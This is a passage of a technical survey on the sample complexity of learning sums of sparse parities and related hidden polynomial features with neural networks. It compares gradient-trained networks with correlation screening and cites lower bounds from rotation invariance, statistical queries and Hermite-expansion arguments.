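The guarantee uses 2d · 2^s samples for the first step (about 61,000 in the example) and 4,096ds² for the last (about 12 million). The algorithm works only if some label value occurs for just one combination of the terms' signs. The largest value does if the coefficients are all positive or have been changed by small random amounts. The running time is polynomial in d and 2^s but doesn't depend on the size of the terms, so the method suits a few large blocks. Screening suits many small ones, where 2^L is too large: with L = d/3 blocks, it is already about 10³⁰ at d = 300.

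Kocaoglu and colleagues call it an outstanding open problem to learn every polynomial with s terms from random examples in time polynomial in d, with any dependence on s. The obstacle is again computing time rather than the number of samples. *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (Haviv and Regev, 2015) proves that about ds log s random samples determine a function with s terms if it takes only two values. At least about s(d − log₂ s) samples are necessary, so the bound is nearly exact, but no efficient algorithm is known. A sum of several parities takes more than two values, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

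The results of van Doornmalen and colleagues do cover this case, since they allow real-valued polynomials. For s terms and n variables, with s at most n, they find that about sn labels are necessary and sufficient without noise, up to logarithmic factors, and about ns² with noise. In the notation used so far, n = d and s = d/k, so these are of order d² and d³. Both are higher than the d log d that screening needs, for three reasons.

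First, their terms can have any number of variables, so the learner has to choose among 2^d products, and d replaces log C(d, k).

The second difference is how they measure the error. They require the prediction to be within ε of the true value on all 2^d inputs, while Wang and colleagues, like most of the field, average the squared error over random inputs. The average can be small even when the errors on rare inputs are large. This matters for the application van Doornmalen and colleagues have in mind, which is using the learned polynomial to search for the best input, because the search may select one of those rare inputs. An error of at most ε on every input also guarantees that every coefficient is accurate to within ε. After division by √L, the coefficients of p are 1/L, so an error below 1/(2L) on every input would be enough to identify all the blocks, but a fixed ε would not be enough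 once L is large.

Finally, the lower bound of order ns² is for functions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with noise that stays fixed as s grows. A sum of s equally weighted parities then has variance 1/s, so the noise grows relative to the signal. If the noise variance also shrank like 1/s, the lower bound would drop to order ns.

Their query model lets the learner choose each input after seeing all the earlier labels, whereas Wang and colleagues and the screening calculation use random inputs. This freedom doesn't improve the order of the sample count in the noisy case. Their upper bound comes from random inputs and correlation screening, which computes an average for each of the 2^d products and keeps the s largest.

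### Blocks along unknown directions

In the rotated version, there is no finite list of candidates, so we count unknown real numbers instead. The first direction is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions and has d − 1 free numbers. The second must also be at right angles to the first and has d − 2, and so on. If the blocks use all d directions, the total is

(d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 1 = d(d − 1)/2,

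which is 435 in the example. For k ≥ 3, all of these numbers matter. For k = 2 with equal weights, where p leaves the blocks ambiguous, only d²/4 of them do. In both cases the count is of order d². With noisy labels, each of which carries a limited amount of information, the number of samples must also be at least of this order.

The table below compares sample counts for k = 3 and exact labels p(x). The second and third columns are for ±1 inputs, and the screening figures allow a 1% chance of failure.

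| Inputs d | Minimum labels, axis-aligned | Samples for screening, axis-aligned | Unknown numbers, rotated | Coefficients of a general degree-3 form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 | 1,090 | 435 | 4,960 |
| 300 | 374 | 16,500 | 44,850 | 4.5 million |
| 3,000 | 3,820 | 220,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 billion |

The count in the last column effectively determines how many samples the three-layer network needs. For k = 2, the number of unknowns and the number of coefficients are both of order d². For k ≥ 3, the number of unknowns stays at about d²/2, while the number of coefficients grows like d^k/k!.

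Counting unknowns doesn't prove that this many labels determine p. *Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Recovering Low-Rank Tensors from Symmetric Rank-One Measurements* (Kızıldağ, 2025) proves a result of this kind for polynomials that are a weighted sum of r terms of the form ⟨w, x⟩^k, under a broad range of input distributions that includes Gaussian ones. If the number of exact labels is at least C · r · d, for some constant C greater than 2k², then with probability 1 only one such polynomial fits them all.

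A sum of sparse parities has this form. By the identity for 24abc, four cubes are enough for a block of three variables, so r is at most 4L = 4d/3. The theorem then needs slightly more than 24d² labels, which is the order expected from the count of unknowns. But the constant is large. At d = 30, the theorem needs about 21,600 labels, more than the 4,960 coefficients of a general degree-3 form. It needs fewer labels than there are coefficients only once d reaches about 141. At d = 3,000, it needs about 216 million labels, while a general form has about 4.5 billion coefficients.

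Kızıldağ also considers a learner that ignores the limit on r and accepts any degree-k form that fits the labels. With at least as many labels as coefficients, the fit is unique. With even one label fewer, some forms fit all the labels but have arbitrarily large errors on new inputs. A learner that uses fewer labels therefore needs some way to favor polynomials with few terms.

Finding the polynomial with the smallest r that fits the data is NP-hard in general, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every data set. Kızıldağ leaves open how many samples an efficient method would need. For k ≥ 3, on the order of d² samples determine the answer, while fitting all the coefficients takes about d^k samples but runs in polynomial time. A feature with no block structure, whose degree-k coefficients are all independent, would also have about d^k unknowns. In the worst case, even choosing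 the inputs freely doesn't help with such features. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) proves that learning every bounded polynomial of degree at most k exactly, on ±1 inputs, takes as many queries as there are coefficients, which is 4,526 for cubics in thirty variables.

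## Why do gradient-trained networks need more samples than the blocks require?

In the thirty-input example, correlation screening finds all ten blocks from about 1,000 examples, whereas the theorem for the three-layer network requires more than 27,000. Screening benefits from assuming that the blocks line up with the coordinate axes, which leaves only 4,060 candidate triples, and from testing every candidate on the same examples. A fully connected network with symmetric initial weights can't use that alignment, and ordinary gradient training tests far fewer candidates with each example.

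### Why a fully connected network has no preferred axes

The first layer of a fully connected network depends on an input only through its dot products with the weight vectors. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why training preserves this property. The gradient for a first-layer neuron is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends only on dot products and labels. Rotating all the training inputs therefore rotates the gradients, and with them the weights after every step. A test input rotated the same way has the same dot products with the rotated weights as the original input had with the unrotated weights, so the prediction stays the same. The argument requires initial weights without a preferred direction, such as Gaussian ones, but the later layers can have any form.

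With Gaussian inputs, such a network has the same expected error on axis-aligned blocks as on any rotated copy of the problem, just as a rotation-invariant kernel does. Its expected error on the axis-aligned problem therefore equals its average error over all rotations. On a randomly rotated problem, no learner can do better than the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible use of the data but isn't given the rotation. The error of that predictor is therefore a lower bound for every rotation-invariant learner on the original, axis-aligned problem.

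Warmuth and colleagues calculate this limit for a very simple target, in which the label is the first coordinate x₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The training inputs are d random perpendicular vectors of length √d, each repeated m times with fresh noise, so there are n = md examples. Every rotation-invariant learner then has an expected squared error of at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

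Apart from its first factor, this bound is the error of the best estimate of a direction when every direction is equally likely. With σ² = 1, bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes about 2,900 examples for d = 30 and about 30,000 for d = 300. A learner built on the assumption that the label is a single coordinate plus noise only has to identify that coordinate. With 300 Gaussian input coordinates, it can do this from about a hundred examples by picking the coordinate with the highest correlation with the label.

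Noise is essential here, because without it linear regression, which is rotation-invariant, recovers x₁ exactly from d examples. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, show that sampling labels from an uncorrupted target supplies enough noise. In their setting each label is +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of s of the d inputs. If the learner received the probabilities, slightly more than d examples would determine the weights. With n sampled labels, every rotation-invariant learner has an excess logistic loss of order at least (d − 1)/n, while a simple method that isn't rotation-invariant achieves (s log d)/n. For s = 1 and d = 3,000, ignoring constants, the first loss is about 375 times the second.

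Both papers prove their numerical bounds only for sparse linear targets, but the symmetry argument applies to any target. It implies that axis-aligned sums of sparse parities are as hard for a rotation-invariant network to learn as rotated ones. By the estimate for rotated blocks, the network therefore needs on the order of d² examples when labels have limited precision, compared with d log d for screening.

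For k = 2, this accounts for all the examples the three-layer network needs, which is also about d². For k = 3, it accounts for the increase from d log d to d², but the theorem for the network requires about d³ examples.

### When the symmetry argument fails

Inputs of +1 and −1 lie on the corners of a cube, so their distribution isn't rotationally symmetric. A rotation-invariant method could in principle find the cube's axes from the inputs alone and then screen the triples. Renumbering the coordinates or flipping their signs does preserve the distribution, and a fully connected network with symmetric initial weights trains equally well after either change. But this symmetry doesn't put the network at a disadvantage to screening, which doesn't use the numbering or the signs either.

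The optimizer can also break the symmetry. Warmuth and colleagues replace each first-layer weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and run gradient descent on u and v. In their linear problem, the weights pass very close to the sparse target before they start to fit the noise. Adam also treats each coordinate separately, but it fits the noise before the signal. Since Wang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, the lower bound for rotation-invariant learners doesn't cover their simulations.

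### Learning from averages

The gap between d² and d³ has to do with computing time rather than with how many labels determine the blocks.

The statistical query model is a standard way to study this problem. In this model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. A query is correlational if its function has the form φ(x)·y. Gradient descent on the squared error is close to this model because every gradient is an average over examples.

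Suppose the target is an unknown product of three out of 300 variables, so there are 4,455,100 candidates. If φ has average square 1, its squared correlations with all the candidates add up to at most 1, as in the counting argument for kernels. Fewer than 100 candidates can therefore have a correlation with φ above 0.1 in absolute value. With a tolerance of 0.1, an answer of 0 rules out only those candidates, so in the worst case the learner needs more than 44,000 queries.

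This limit applies to the number of queries and doesn't imply that equally many examples are needed. Screening makes all 4,455,100 queries, but about 165 examples are enough to answer them reliably when the target is a single parity. In its simplest theoretical form, stochastic gradient descent uses each example for only one update. Each example yields only one number per weight, so a network with few neurons needs many examples to answer enough queries.

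### The signal in a gradient

We can calculate how weak the signal is for one neuron. Let the neuron compute (w·x)³, with thirty weights of +1 or −1, and let the label be y = x₁x₂x₃. Apart from a constant factor, the first gradient for the weight on x₁ is the average of

y · x₁ · 3(w·x)².

Since y·x₁ = x₂x₃ on ±1 inputs, this average picks out the x₂x₃ term of the square, which gives 6w₂w₃, or ±6. For the weight on an irrelevant input such as x₄, the average is exactly 0, because y·x₄ is a product of four variables and the square contains products of at most two.

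The square also contains 434 other pairs, which act as noise. With n examples, the average fluctuates by about 154/√n, which is 5.1 for 900 examples, almost as large as the signal, and 1.5 for 10,000. In general the fluctuation is about 5.2d/√n for large d, so the signal becomes visible at around d² examples. For a parity of k variables, the same reasoning gives around d^(k−1) examples.

If the neuron instead has weights of 1 on x₂ and x₃ and 0 elsewhere, the signal for x₁ is again 6, but the fluctuation is at most about 8.5/√n, so fifty examples are plenty. If the nonzero weights are on x₂ and x₄, the average gradient is 0 for all thirty weights. A neuron therefore gets a strong signal only after its weights are concentrated on all but one of the right variables.

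In Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, this leads to a trade-off between examples and neurons. Small groups of inputs produce stronger gradients, but the network then needs more neurons to ensure that some group contains the right variables. For a single parity and an idealized learner that receives noisy gradients, the number of examples times the *effective width* has to reach about d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. The effective width counts how many substantially different functions the neurons compute, so duplicate neurons don't help. For k = 3 and d = 30, the product is about 900. Ignoring constants, a few neurons could detect the signal with about 900 examples, and about 900 sufficiently different neurons could detect it with very few.

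Singh and colleagues also warn that if the effective width exceeds the number of examples, the output layer may fit the training set before the first layer has learned any useful features.

### A lower bound for noisy gradient descent

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) combines the symmetry of the network with the limits on averages. In its model, the learner follows the exact average gradient, as if it had unlimited data, but Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ is added to every weight at each step. The noise makes a proof possible, because without such restrictions, stochastic gradient descent on a specially constructed network can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

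Their bound depends on a number C, called the alignment. To compute it, we take the target and all its copies under the symmetries of the training algorithm, and look for the single function that has the highest average squared correlation with them. After T steps with step size η, the probability that the squared error is at least ε below that of the constant prediction 0 is at most

ηR√(TC)/(2τ) + C/ε,

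where R is a cap on the length of the network's gradient.

On ±1 inputs, the symmetries renumber the variables and flip their signs. We can then compute the alignment, C, from the Fourier expansion. For each degree j, we add up the squared coefficients and divide by the number of products of j variables, and C is the largest of these ratios. For a single product of three variables out of thirty, C = 1/4,060. The sum of ten blocks has the same C, because its ten squared coefficients, each equal to 1/10, also add up to 1.

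If ηR = 2τ, the network needs about 1,000 steps at d = 30 and about 1.1 million at d = 300 to have an even chance of reducing the error by 0.1. With labels p³, scaled to variance 1, the number of steps rises by a factor of about 1.55, as does the number of samples needed for screening.

Depth doesn't help a fully connected network begin to learn. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that noisy gradient descent on such a network can efficiently do slightly better than a constant prediction if and only if the target has a noticeable coefficient on some product of very few or almost all of the variables. Two layers are enough whenever this is possible. A sum of sparse parities with fixed k meets the condition, since its coefficients are 1/√L.

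The theorem limits steps and precision, so it doesn't directly determine the number of examples. With exact averages, a learner could make one very precise measurement instead of many rough ones.

### Results for a single parity

Most theorems about gradient-trained networks and parities concern one parity among many irrelevant inputs. So does the "disjoint parity" problem of Barak and colleagues, despite its name. Their analysis of it shows why training curves for parities often look flat for a long time. The network takes much longer to become slightly better than guessing than to go from there to perfect.

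*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures the difficulty of a target by its leap, the largest number of new variables the learner has to find at once. A single parity of k variables has leap k. The paper conjectures that stochastic gradient descent needs about d^max(k−1, 1) fresh examples to learn a target of leap k, and proves this for a class of targets on Gaussian inputs.

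In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) show that d^(k−1) samples are enough to learn a k-sparse parity on ±1 inputs. They also compare earlier theorems, including Glasgow's for k = 2 and Suzuki and colleagues' for mean-field Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise to the weights. The table gives the number of samples for a fixed accuracy, omitting constants and logarithms.

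| Year | Work | Parity | Model and training | Width | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Barak and colleagues | any k, ±1 inputs | two-layer ReLU network, stochastic gradient descent | exponential in k, independent of d | d^(k+1) |
| 2023 | Glasgow | k = 2, ±1 inputs | two-layer ReLU network, stochastic gradient descent | a power of log d | d |
| 2023 | Suzuki and colleagues | any k, ±1 inputs | two-layer network, mean-field Langevin dynamics | e^d | d |
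| 2023 | Abbe and colleagues | k ≥ 2, Gaussian inputs | two-layer network, layer-wise stochastic gradient descent with projections | independent of d | d^(k−1) |
| 2023 | *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* | any k, ±1 inputs | two-layer ReLU network, s non-zero initial weights per neuron | (d/s)^k | (s/k)^(k−1) · d² |
| 2024 | Kou and colleagues | any k, ±1 inputs | two-layer network with activation z^k, sign-based updates | exponential in k, independent of d | d^(k−1) |

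In the result of Suzuki and colleagues, the network learns from few samples but needs an impractical amount of computation. Its width of e^d is about 10¹³ neurons at d = 30, and the number of training steps is also exponential in d. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* shows a milder version of the same trade-off. If s is only slightly larger than k, about d² samples are enough for any fixed k, but the network needs about d^k neurons.

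Several of these methods give up rotation invariance. Abbe and colleagues limit the size of each first-layer weight separately, which singles out the coordinate axes. Kou and colleagues keep only the sign of each gradient component, setting small components to 0. In the cube example, this removes the 27 irrelevant inputs once there are enough examples to distinguish 6 from 0. The remaining weights form patterns of +1 and −1 on the three relevant inputs, and eight neurons, one for each pattern, represent the parity exactly.

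Changing the data can also reduce the difficulty. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), each input differs from the previous one by random flips of some variables, as in a random walk. A two-layer network with about d neurons then learns any parity of fixed size k in a number of steps proportional to d, with batches of order d examples. Such successive inputs would be very informative for a sum of parities, because they allow comparisons that independent examples don't. If only x₄ flips, p changes by twice the product of its block, divided by √L, so comparing the two values of p reveals x₄x₅x₆.

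### Using the same examples again

The exponent k − 1 isn't a fundamental limit. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that d^max(k/2, 1) samples would be optimal if training could reuse examples. For k = 3 and d = 30, that is d^1.5, or about 164 samples, compared with 900 for d².

Later work confirms that reusing examples can help, at least for targets that depend on a single direction. If gradient descent takes two steps on the same examples, the second gradient depends on how the first step changed the weights, which in turn depended on the labels. The second step therefore contains squares of labels as well as the labels themselves. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that with very small steps, the number of samples is the same as without reuse, while with larger steps it can fall to about d. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026)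 also obtains a sample count proportional to d for polynomials of one direction, but notes that reuse may not be optimal for some harder targets.

Squared labels are useful when, for example, the inputs are Gaussian and the label is the single product y = x₁x₂x₃. The label is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree 1 or 2, but y²(x₁² − 1) averages 2, while y²(x₄² − 1) averages 0. Inputs whose labels are large in magnitude tend to have large components in the three relevant directions, so a learner can find these directions from quadratic statistics, which take far fewer samples than cubic ones.

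*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) develops this idea for labels that depend on a fixed number r of Gaussian directions. Its exponent k* is the degree of the statistics needed to find the next directions when the learner may first apply any function to the label. A method based on the eigenvectors of a matrix succeeds with about d^max(1, k*/2) samples. A lower bound of the same order holds for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a broad class of efficient algorithms. For polynomial targets, k* is at most 2, so about d samples are enough. For the sign of a product of r Gaussian variables, k* = r, so the number is about d^(r/2). Applying a function to this label, such as squaring it, adds no information because the label takes only two values.

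These results prove that efficient algorithms can do better than d^(k−1), but the matrix method isn't a gradient-trained network. The number of directions must also stay fixed as d grows.

### What changes with d/k parities

The number of directions that a sum of sparse parities depends on grows with d, so no fixed number of variables is enough for a good prediction. With 1,000 blocks, for example, three of them explain only 0.3% of the variance of p.

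Each block also produces a weaker gradient. In the cube example with label p(x), the signal for the weight on x₁ is 6w₂w₃/√10, about 1.9 in size instead of 6. The noise stays about the same because the labels still have variance 1. To restore the ratio of signal to noise, we need ten times as many examples. With L blocks, the number of samples rises from d^(k−1) to

L · d^(k−1),

which is of order d^k when L is proportional to d. This isn't a lower bound for all forms of gradient training, but it shows how a method that needs d^(k−1) samples for one parity can end up needing d^k for the sum.

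Setting small gradients to 0 also doesn't isolate a block in the sign-based method. That step removes irrelevant inputs when there is only one parity, but with ten blocks of three variables, all thirty inputs are relevant and their gradients have the same expected size. A rough calculation suggests that the updates would keep a neuron's weights on a block if the product of those weights has the right sign and shrink them otherwise. About half of the blocks would survive in a typical neuron, and only about one neuron in a hundred would keep exactly one block.

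Squared labels lose their advantage too. On ±1 inputs, p² is a constant plus six-variable products of two blocks. Any other function of p also contains only products of whole blocks, so it has no terms of degree 1 or 2. On Gaussian inputs, the average of p² times xₐ² − 1 is 2/L for every one of the thirty inputs, and the average of p² times the product of two different inputs is 0. The matrix of these averages is therefore a multiple of the identity, so its eigenvectors contain no information about the blocks. This agrees with Damian and colleagues, since their method only has to find the subspace that contains the relevant directions, which is the whole space when all d directions are relevant.

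Even for smaller numbers of directions, the constants in their theorem can be very large. Damian and colleagues give the example

y = Z₁² + … + Z_(r−1)² + sign(Z₁Z₂⋯Z_r),

where the Zs are measurements along unknown perpendicular directions. About rd samples reveal the subspace of the first r − 1 directions, but the sum of squares looks the same however we rotate them within it. To use the sign term, the learner has to find the right rotation, and they conjecture that this takes a number of samples exponential in r.

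The leap result has a similar limitation, because its theorem assumes a fixed number of relevant variables. If it applied here, the formula would give d^(k−1) samples, since the blocks share no variables and the leap of their sum is therefore k. Abbe and colleagues think the leap probably remains relevant when the number of variables grows, but that fitting the function may then become demanding even after the network has found them.

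### Sums of functions of one direction

The closest theorem for a growing number of terms concerns ridge functions, which depend on the input through a single direction. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, consider

f(x) = (1/√M) · (f₁(⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + f_M(⟨v_M, x⟩)),

with Gaussian inputs and nearly perpendicular unknown directions. Each fₘ is a polynomial whose Hermite expansion starts at the same degree s, which must be at least 3. An example is the hidden feature in the simulations of Wang and colleagues, a sum of degree-3 Hermite polynomials h₃(xᵢ) with random signs.

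The network has two layers and trains them one after the other. During the first phase, Oko and colleagues use a loss that depends only on the correlation between output and label, so the neurons don't influence one another. They prove that for each term some neurons turn towards its direction. The second phase fits the output weights, and an optional penalty on their absolute values helps to select the neurons that have found a direction. For a fixed error, the whole procedure takes about

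M · d^(s−1)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. If M is proportional to d and s = k, this is again d^k. Unlike the theorem of Wang and colleagues, it does show that the first layer finds the individual terms.

If we equate a tolerance of τ with 1/τ² samples, the lower bound for correlational methods is about M · d^(s/2) samples. For s = 3 and M proportional to d, that is d^2.5, while the network needs d³, which leaves some room for improvement. A second lower bound covers all statistical queries, including those that transform the labels. For suitable degrees, its exponent can be arbitrarily large even when M grows only like a small power of d. The methods that learn polynomials of a few directions from about d samples therefore don't extend to sums with many terms.

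The theorem does not cover a sum of L = d/3 sparse parities even if we write each block of three variables as a combination of four cubes, along directions such as (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). This meets the condition on the degree, because the linear parts of the cubes cancel and we can replace each cube by a multiple of h₃. But any two of the four directions, scaled to length 1, have a dot product of 1/3 or −1/3. With that much overlap, the theorem allows fewer than about √d terms, and the d/3 blocks require 4d/3. The theorem also has no outer link function, so it covers p at best, not g(p(x)).

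The same mechanism may still apply. For k = 3, a single neuron with weights of fixed total size has the highest correlation with p when all the weight is on one block, divided equally among its three variables. Training that pushes each neuron towards a higher correlation could therefore lead different neurons to settle on different blocks. Proving this would require analyzing how the blocks compete within each neuron. The gradient calculation suggests that the number of samples would again be of order d^k.

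### Is there a theorem below d^k?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no theorem showing that a fully connected network trained by a gradient method on independent uniform ±1 or Gaussian inputs can learn a sum of d/k sparse parities with k ≥ 3 from o(d^k) samples. This holds for both p itself and composed targets.

In *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023), the labels depend on a sum of several parities. Each useful direction in the analysis corresponds to the variables of one parity, so the network could find the grouping. However, these directions appear in the gradient because the inputs have a special structure that uniform inputs lack.

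A different architecture could probably use fewer samples. We could compute all 4,060 products in advance, feed them to a single linear neuron, and write each weight as uᵢvᵢ. Training would then have to find ten non-zero weights among 4,060, and gradient descent on u and v favours such sparse solutions. But the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues assumes independent Gaussian inputs and binary labels, so it doesn't cover these products. More importantly, we would have supplied the products ourselves, so training would only have to select them.

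No known lower bound rules out ordinary networks learning from fewer samples than current theorems require. For k = 3 and Gaussian inputs with noisy labels, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least on the order of d² samples, while the best guarantee for a network requires slightly more than d³. At d = 3,000, ignoring constants, the number of samples a network needs could therefore be anywhere from 9 million to 27 billion.

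## Does the result depend on disjoint blocks and on the link function?

The guarantee of about d^k samples assumes many disjoint blocks, which make p nearly Gaussian, and a link function whose average slope isn't zero. We can break these conditions one at a time to see what each contributes and which other hidden features a network could learn in the same way.

### One block, or a few

On ±1 inputs with equal weights, the number of blocks matters surprisingly little. Any function g(p) expands into products of different blocks. A product of two or more blocks has at least 2k variables, so only single blocks are simple enough for stage 1, and by symmetry they all have the same coefficient. For any g and any L, the part of g(p) up to degree k is therefore exactly

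E[g(p)] + E[p·g(p)]·p.

With one block, for example, p is always +1 or −1, so p³ = p and stage 1 learns the whole target when the link is the cube. However, for small L the average slope under a Gaussian can be a poor substitute for E[p·g(p)]. The slope of g(z) = z³ − z averages 2 under a Gaussian, but with one block every label is 0, so E[p·g(p)] is also 0.

On Gaussian inputs, a small number of blocks does more damage. Take a single block of three variables and the link g(z) = z + z² − 1. The best cubic fit to the labels is

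x₁x₂x₃ + (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − 3).

The fit equals 1 for both (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0), but their labels are 1 and −1, respectively. The second part of the network receives only the value of the fit, so it can't predict both labels correctly.

With L blocks, the unwanted term has variance 6/L, so the error floor rises as the number of blocks falls. At d = 10,000, this variance is 0.0018 if the blocks cover all the inputs, but 0.06 if there are only √d = 100 blocks.

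### Links without a linear part

The *information exponent* of a link function is the lowest degree above 0 that occurs in its Hermite expansion. The theorem requires it to be 1. The simplest link that violates this condition is g(z) = z² − 1, with information exponent 2. On ±1 inputs,

p² − 1 = (2/L) · (sum of all products of two different blocks).

In the thirty-input example, these are 45 products of six variables each, with coefficient 0.2 and a total variance of 1.8. Stage 1 can only fit polynomials of degree up to 3, which are all uncorrelated with the labels, so the best fit is 0. The bottleneck then contains only estimation noise, so stage 2 has no signal to learn from.

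On Gaussian inputs, stage 1 learns only how p² depends on the input's norm, which does not help find the blocks. In the example, the fit approaches (‖x‖² − 30)/10. At d = 30 this accounts for 14% of the label variance, and the share tends to 0 as d grows.

A polynomial fit of degree k fails, but the labels still determine the blocks. Correlation screening over all 593,775 products of six variables would find the 45 true ones from roughly 6,000 samples. Any two of these that overlap share exactly one block, so the variables they have in common are that block.

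Raising the degree of the first activation from 3 to 6 would let stage 1 fit a multiple of p² − 1. Stage 2 could then learn any even link, such as z⁴ minus its mean. That example takes about d⁶ samples, compared with d¹² for a fixed kernel. For the link z² − 1, the kernel also needs only d⁶, so the network has no advantage. Links that combine z² − 1 with odd terms of higher degree would remain a problem for large L, because p² doesn't determine the sign of p.

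At moderate d, a link with zero average slope may still leave a usable signal. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, which has information exponent 3, the degree-3 part of the labels on ±1 inputs is −(2/L)·p. With ten blocks this is −0.2p, which accounts for 0.9% of the labels' variance. By the rough least-squares estimate used earlier, reducing the estimation error to the size of this signal takes almost half a million examples. For large d, the number of examples required grows like d⁵, which is far more than d³ but still less than d⁹. On Gaussian inputs the coefficient of p is 24/L, or 2.4 with ten blocks, and p accounts for 10% of the variance. A simulation at d = 30 with Gaussian inputs would therefore show a much milder failure than the theory predicts for large d.

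### Blocks that share variables

Wang and colleagues conjecture that disjoint blocks aren't necessary. They expect their results to hold whenever p is homogeneous, meaning that all the terms in its Hermite expansion have the same degree, and its distribution is close to a Gaussian. Without homogeneity, stage 1 could also fit powers of p's lower-degree terms. If p had a substantial linear part, for example, the square and cube of that part would have degrees 2 and 3, and stage 1 would fit them along with p.

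Later work uses a condition on the coefficients of p that is easier to check than its distribution. Write p(x) = ⟨A, H_k(x)⟩, where H_k(x) contains all normalized Hermite products of degree k and A is a symmetric array of coefficients with k indices, called a tensor. The contraction of order r takes two copies of A, sets r indices of one equal to r indices of the other, and sums over them. For k = 3 and r = 2, the result is a matrix with entries

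Mᵢⱼ = Σ_ab Aᵢ_ab Aⱼ_ab.

The condition is that the contractions of every order from 1 to k − 1 shrink to 0 in size as d grows, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

*Almost sure central limit theorems via chaos expansions and related results* (2025) explains that multiplying two such polynomials produces contractions. In the expansion of p², the part of degree 2k − 2r depends only on the contraction of order r. The full contraction, r = k, gives the constant, r = 0 gives the part of degree 2k, and orders 1 to k − 1 give the degrees in between. If the contractions of orders 1 to k − 1 are small, p² is almost a constant plus terms of degree 2k, which is what stage 1 needs.

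The same condition determines whether p is close to a Gaussian. Nualart and Peccati proved in 2005 that a sequence of homogeneous polynomials with variance 1 and fixed degree k ≥ 2 approaches a Gaussian exactly when these contractions approach 0, or equivalently when the average of p⁴ approaches 3. *Fourth-Moment Theorems for Sums of Multiple Integrals* (2025) restates the known result that this average is always greater than 3, the value for a Gaussian with variance 1, so p is never exactly Gaussian for a finite number of inputs.

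To see when overlaps do harm, suppose that every triple contains x₁, as in

p(x) = x₁ · (x₂x₃ + x₄x₅ + … + x₂₀x₂₁)/√10.

The table compares this polynomial with disjoint blocks on Gaussian inputs. The last column gives the variance of the unwanted degree-2 part of p².

| Triples | Size of M | Average of p⁴ | Unwanted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 27 | 6 |
| 10, disjoint | 0.18 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
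| 1,000, disjoint | 0.018 | 3.02 | 0.006 |
| 10, all containing x₁ | 0.37 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000, all containing x₁ | 0.33 | 9.02 | 2.004 |

Adding more triples doesn't help if they all depend on x₁, since p is large whenever x₁ is. The entry M₁₁ stays at 1/3, and the degree-2 part of p² always contains x₁² − 1. (On ±1 inputs x₁² is always 1, so this particular problem disappears.)

Milder overlaps are harmless by this test. Suppose each of the thirty variables belongs to two triples, twenty in all, and no two triples share more than one variable. M then has the same size as for ten disjoint blocks, 0.18. Overlaps can still create false triples in p³. For example,

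x₁x₂x₃ · x₁x₄x₅ · x₂x₄x₆ = x₃x₅x₆

on ±1 inputs, because x₁, x₂ and x₄ each occur twice. With twenty triples, such a product has a coefficient of about 0.07 in p³, compared with 0.65 for a true triple. Their combined effect shrinks as d grows, because there are at most about d of them and each squared coefficient is of order d^(−3).

For k = 2, A is a matrix and the only contraction to check is A². Its size is at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, so it vanishes under Wang and colleagues' eigenvalue bound for quadratic features. For k ≥ 3, their theorem still requires separate terms along perpendicular directions. The formula for p² makes the conjecture plausible, but a proof would have to control all powers of p.

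### Several quadratic features

Fu and colleagues study the opposite kind of link, with almost no linear part. Their targets are polynomials of degree q in r quadratic features p₁, …, p_r, where r is much smaller than d and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue bound makes their joint distribution close to r independent Gaussians. A typical target is

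(p₁² + … + p_r²)/√r − √r,

which for r = 1 is p² − 1, the case in which the two-stage algorithm learns nothing. Their network learns such targets from about d⁴ samples, while a fixed kernel needs about d^(2q). The two counts are equal for q = 2, so the network gains an advantage only from q = 3 onwards.

The network recovers the features in one gradient step on its middle layer. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs of the random, frozen first layer, and let w be the small random initial weights of one middle neuron. The activation of this neuron is t² near zero, with derivative 2t, so the gradient contains an extra factor φ(x)·w. With weight decay chosen to cancel the old weights, the new weights are proportional to

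(1/n) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ w.

The step thus multiplies w by a matrix that averages products of two first-layer outputs, weighted by the labels. Since the relevant part of each output is quadratic, their products have degree 4, and the matrix picks up the degree-4 part of h. That part is approximately a combination of the products pᵢpⱼ, whose coefficients are proportional to the average second derivatives of the link. The new weights are therefore close to a combination of r vectors, one for each feature, and the neuron's input before the activation becomes approximately

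c₁p₁(x) + … + c_r p_r(x).

Fu and colleagues assume that the matrix of average second derivatives is invertible. Because w is random, the neurons then together span all r features. If the link has zero average curvature in some direction, the step misses the corresponding combination of features.

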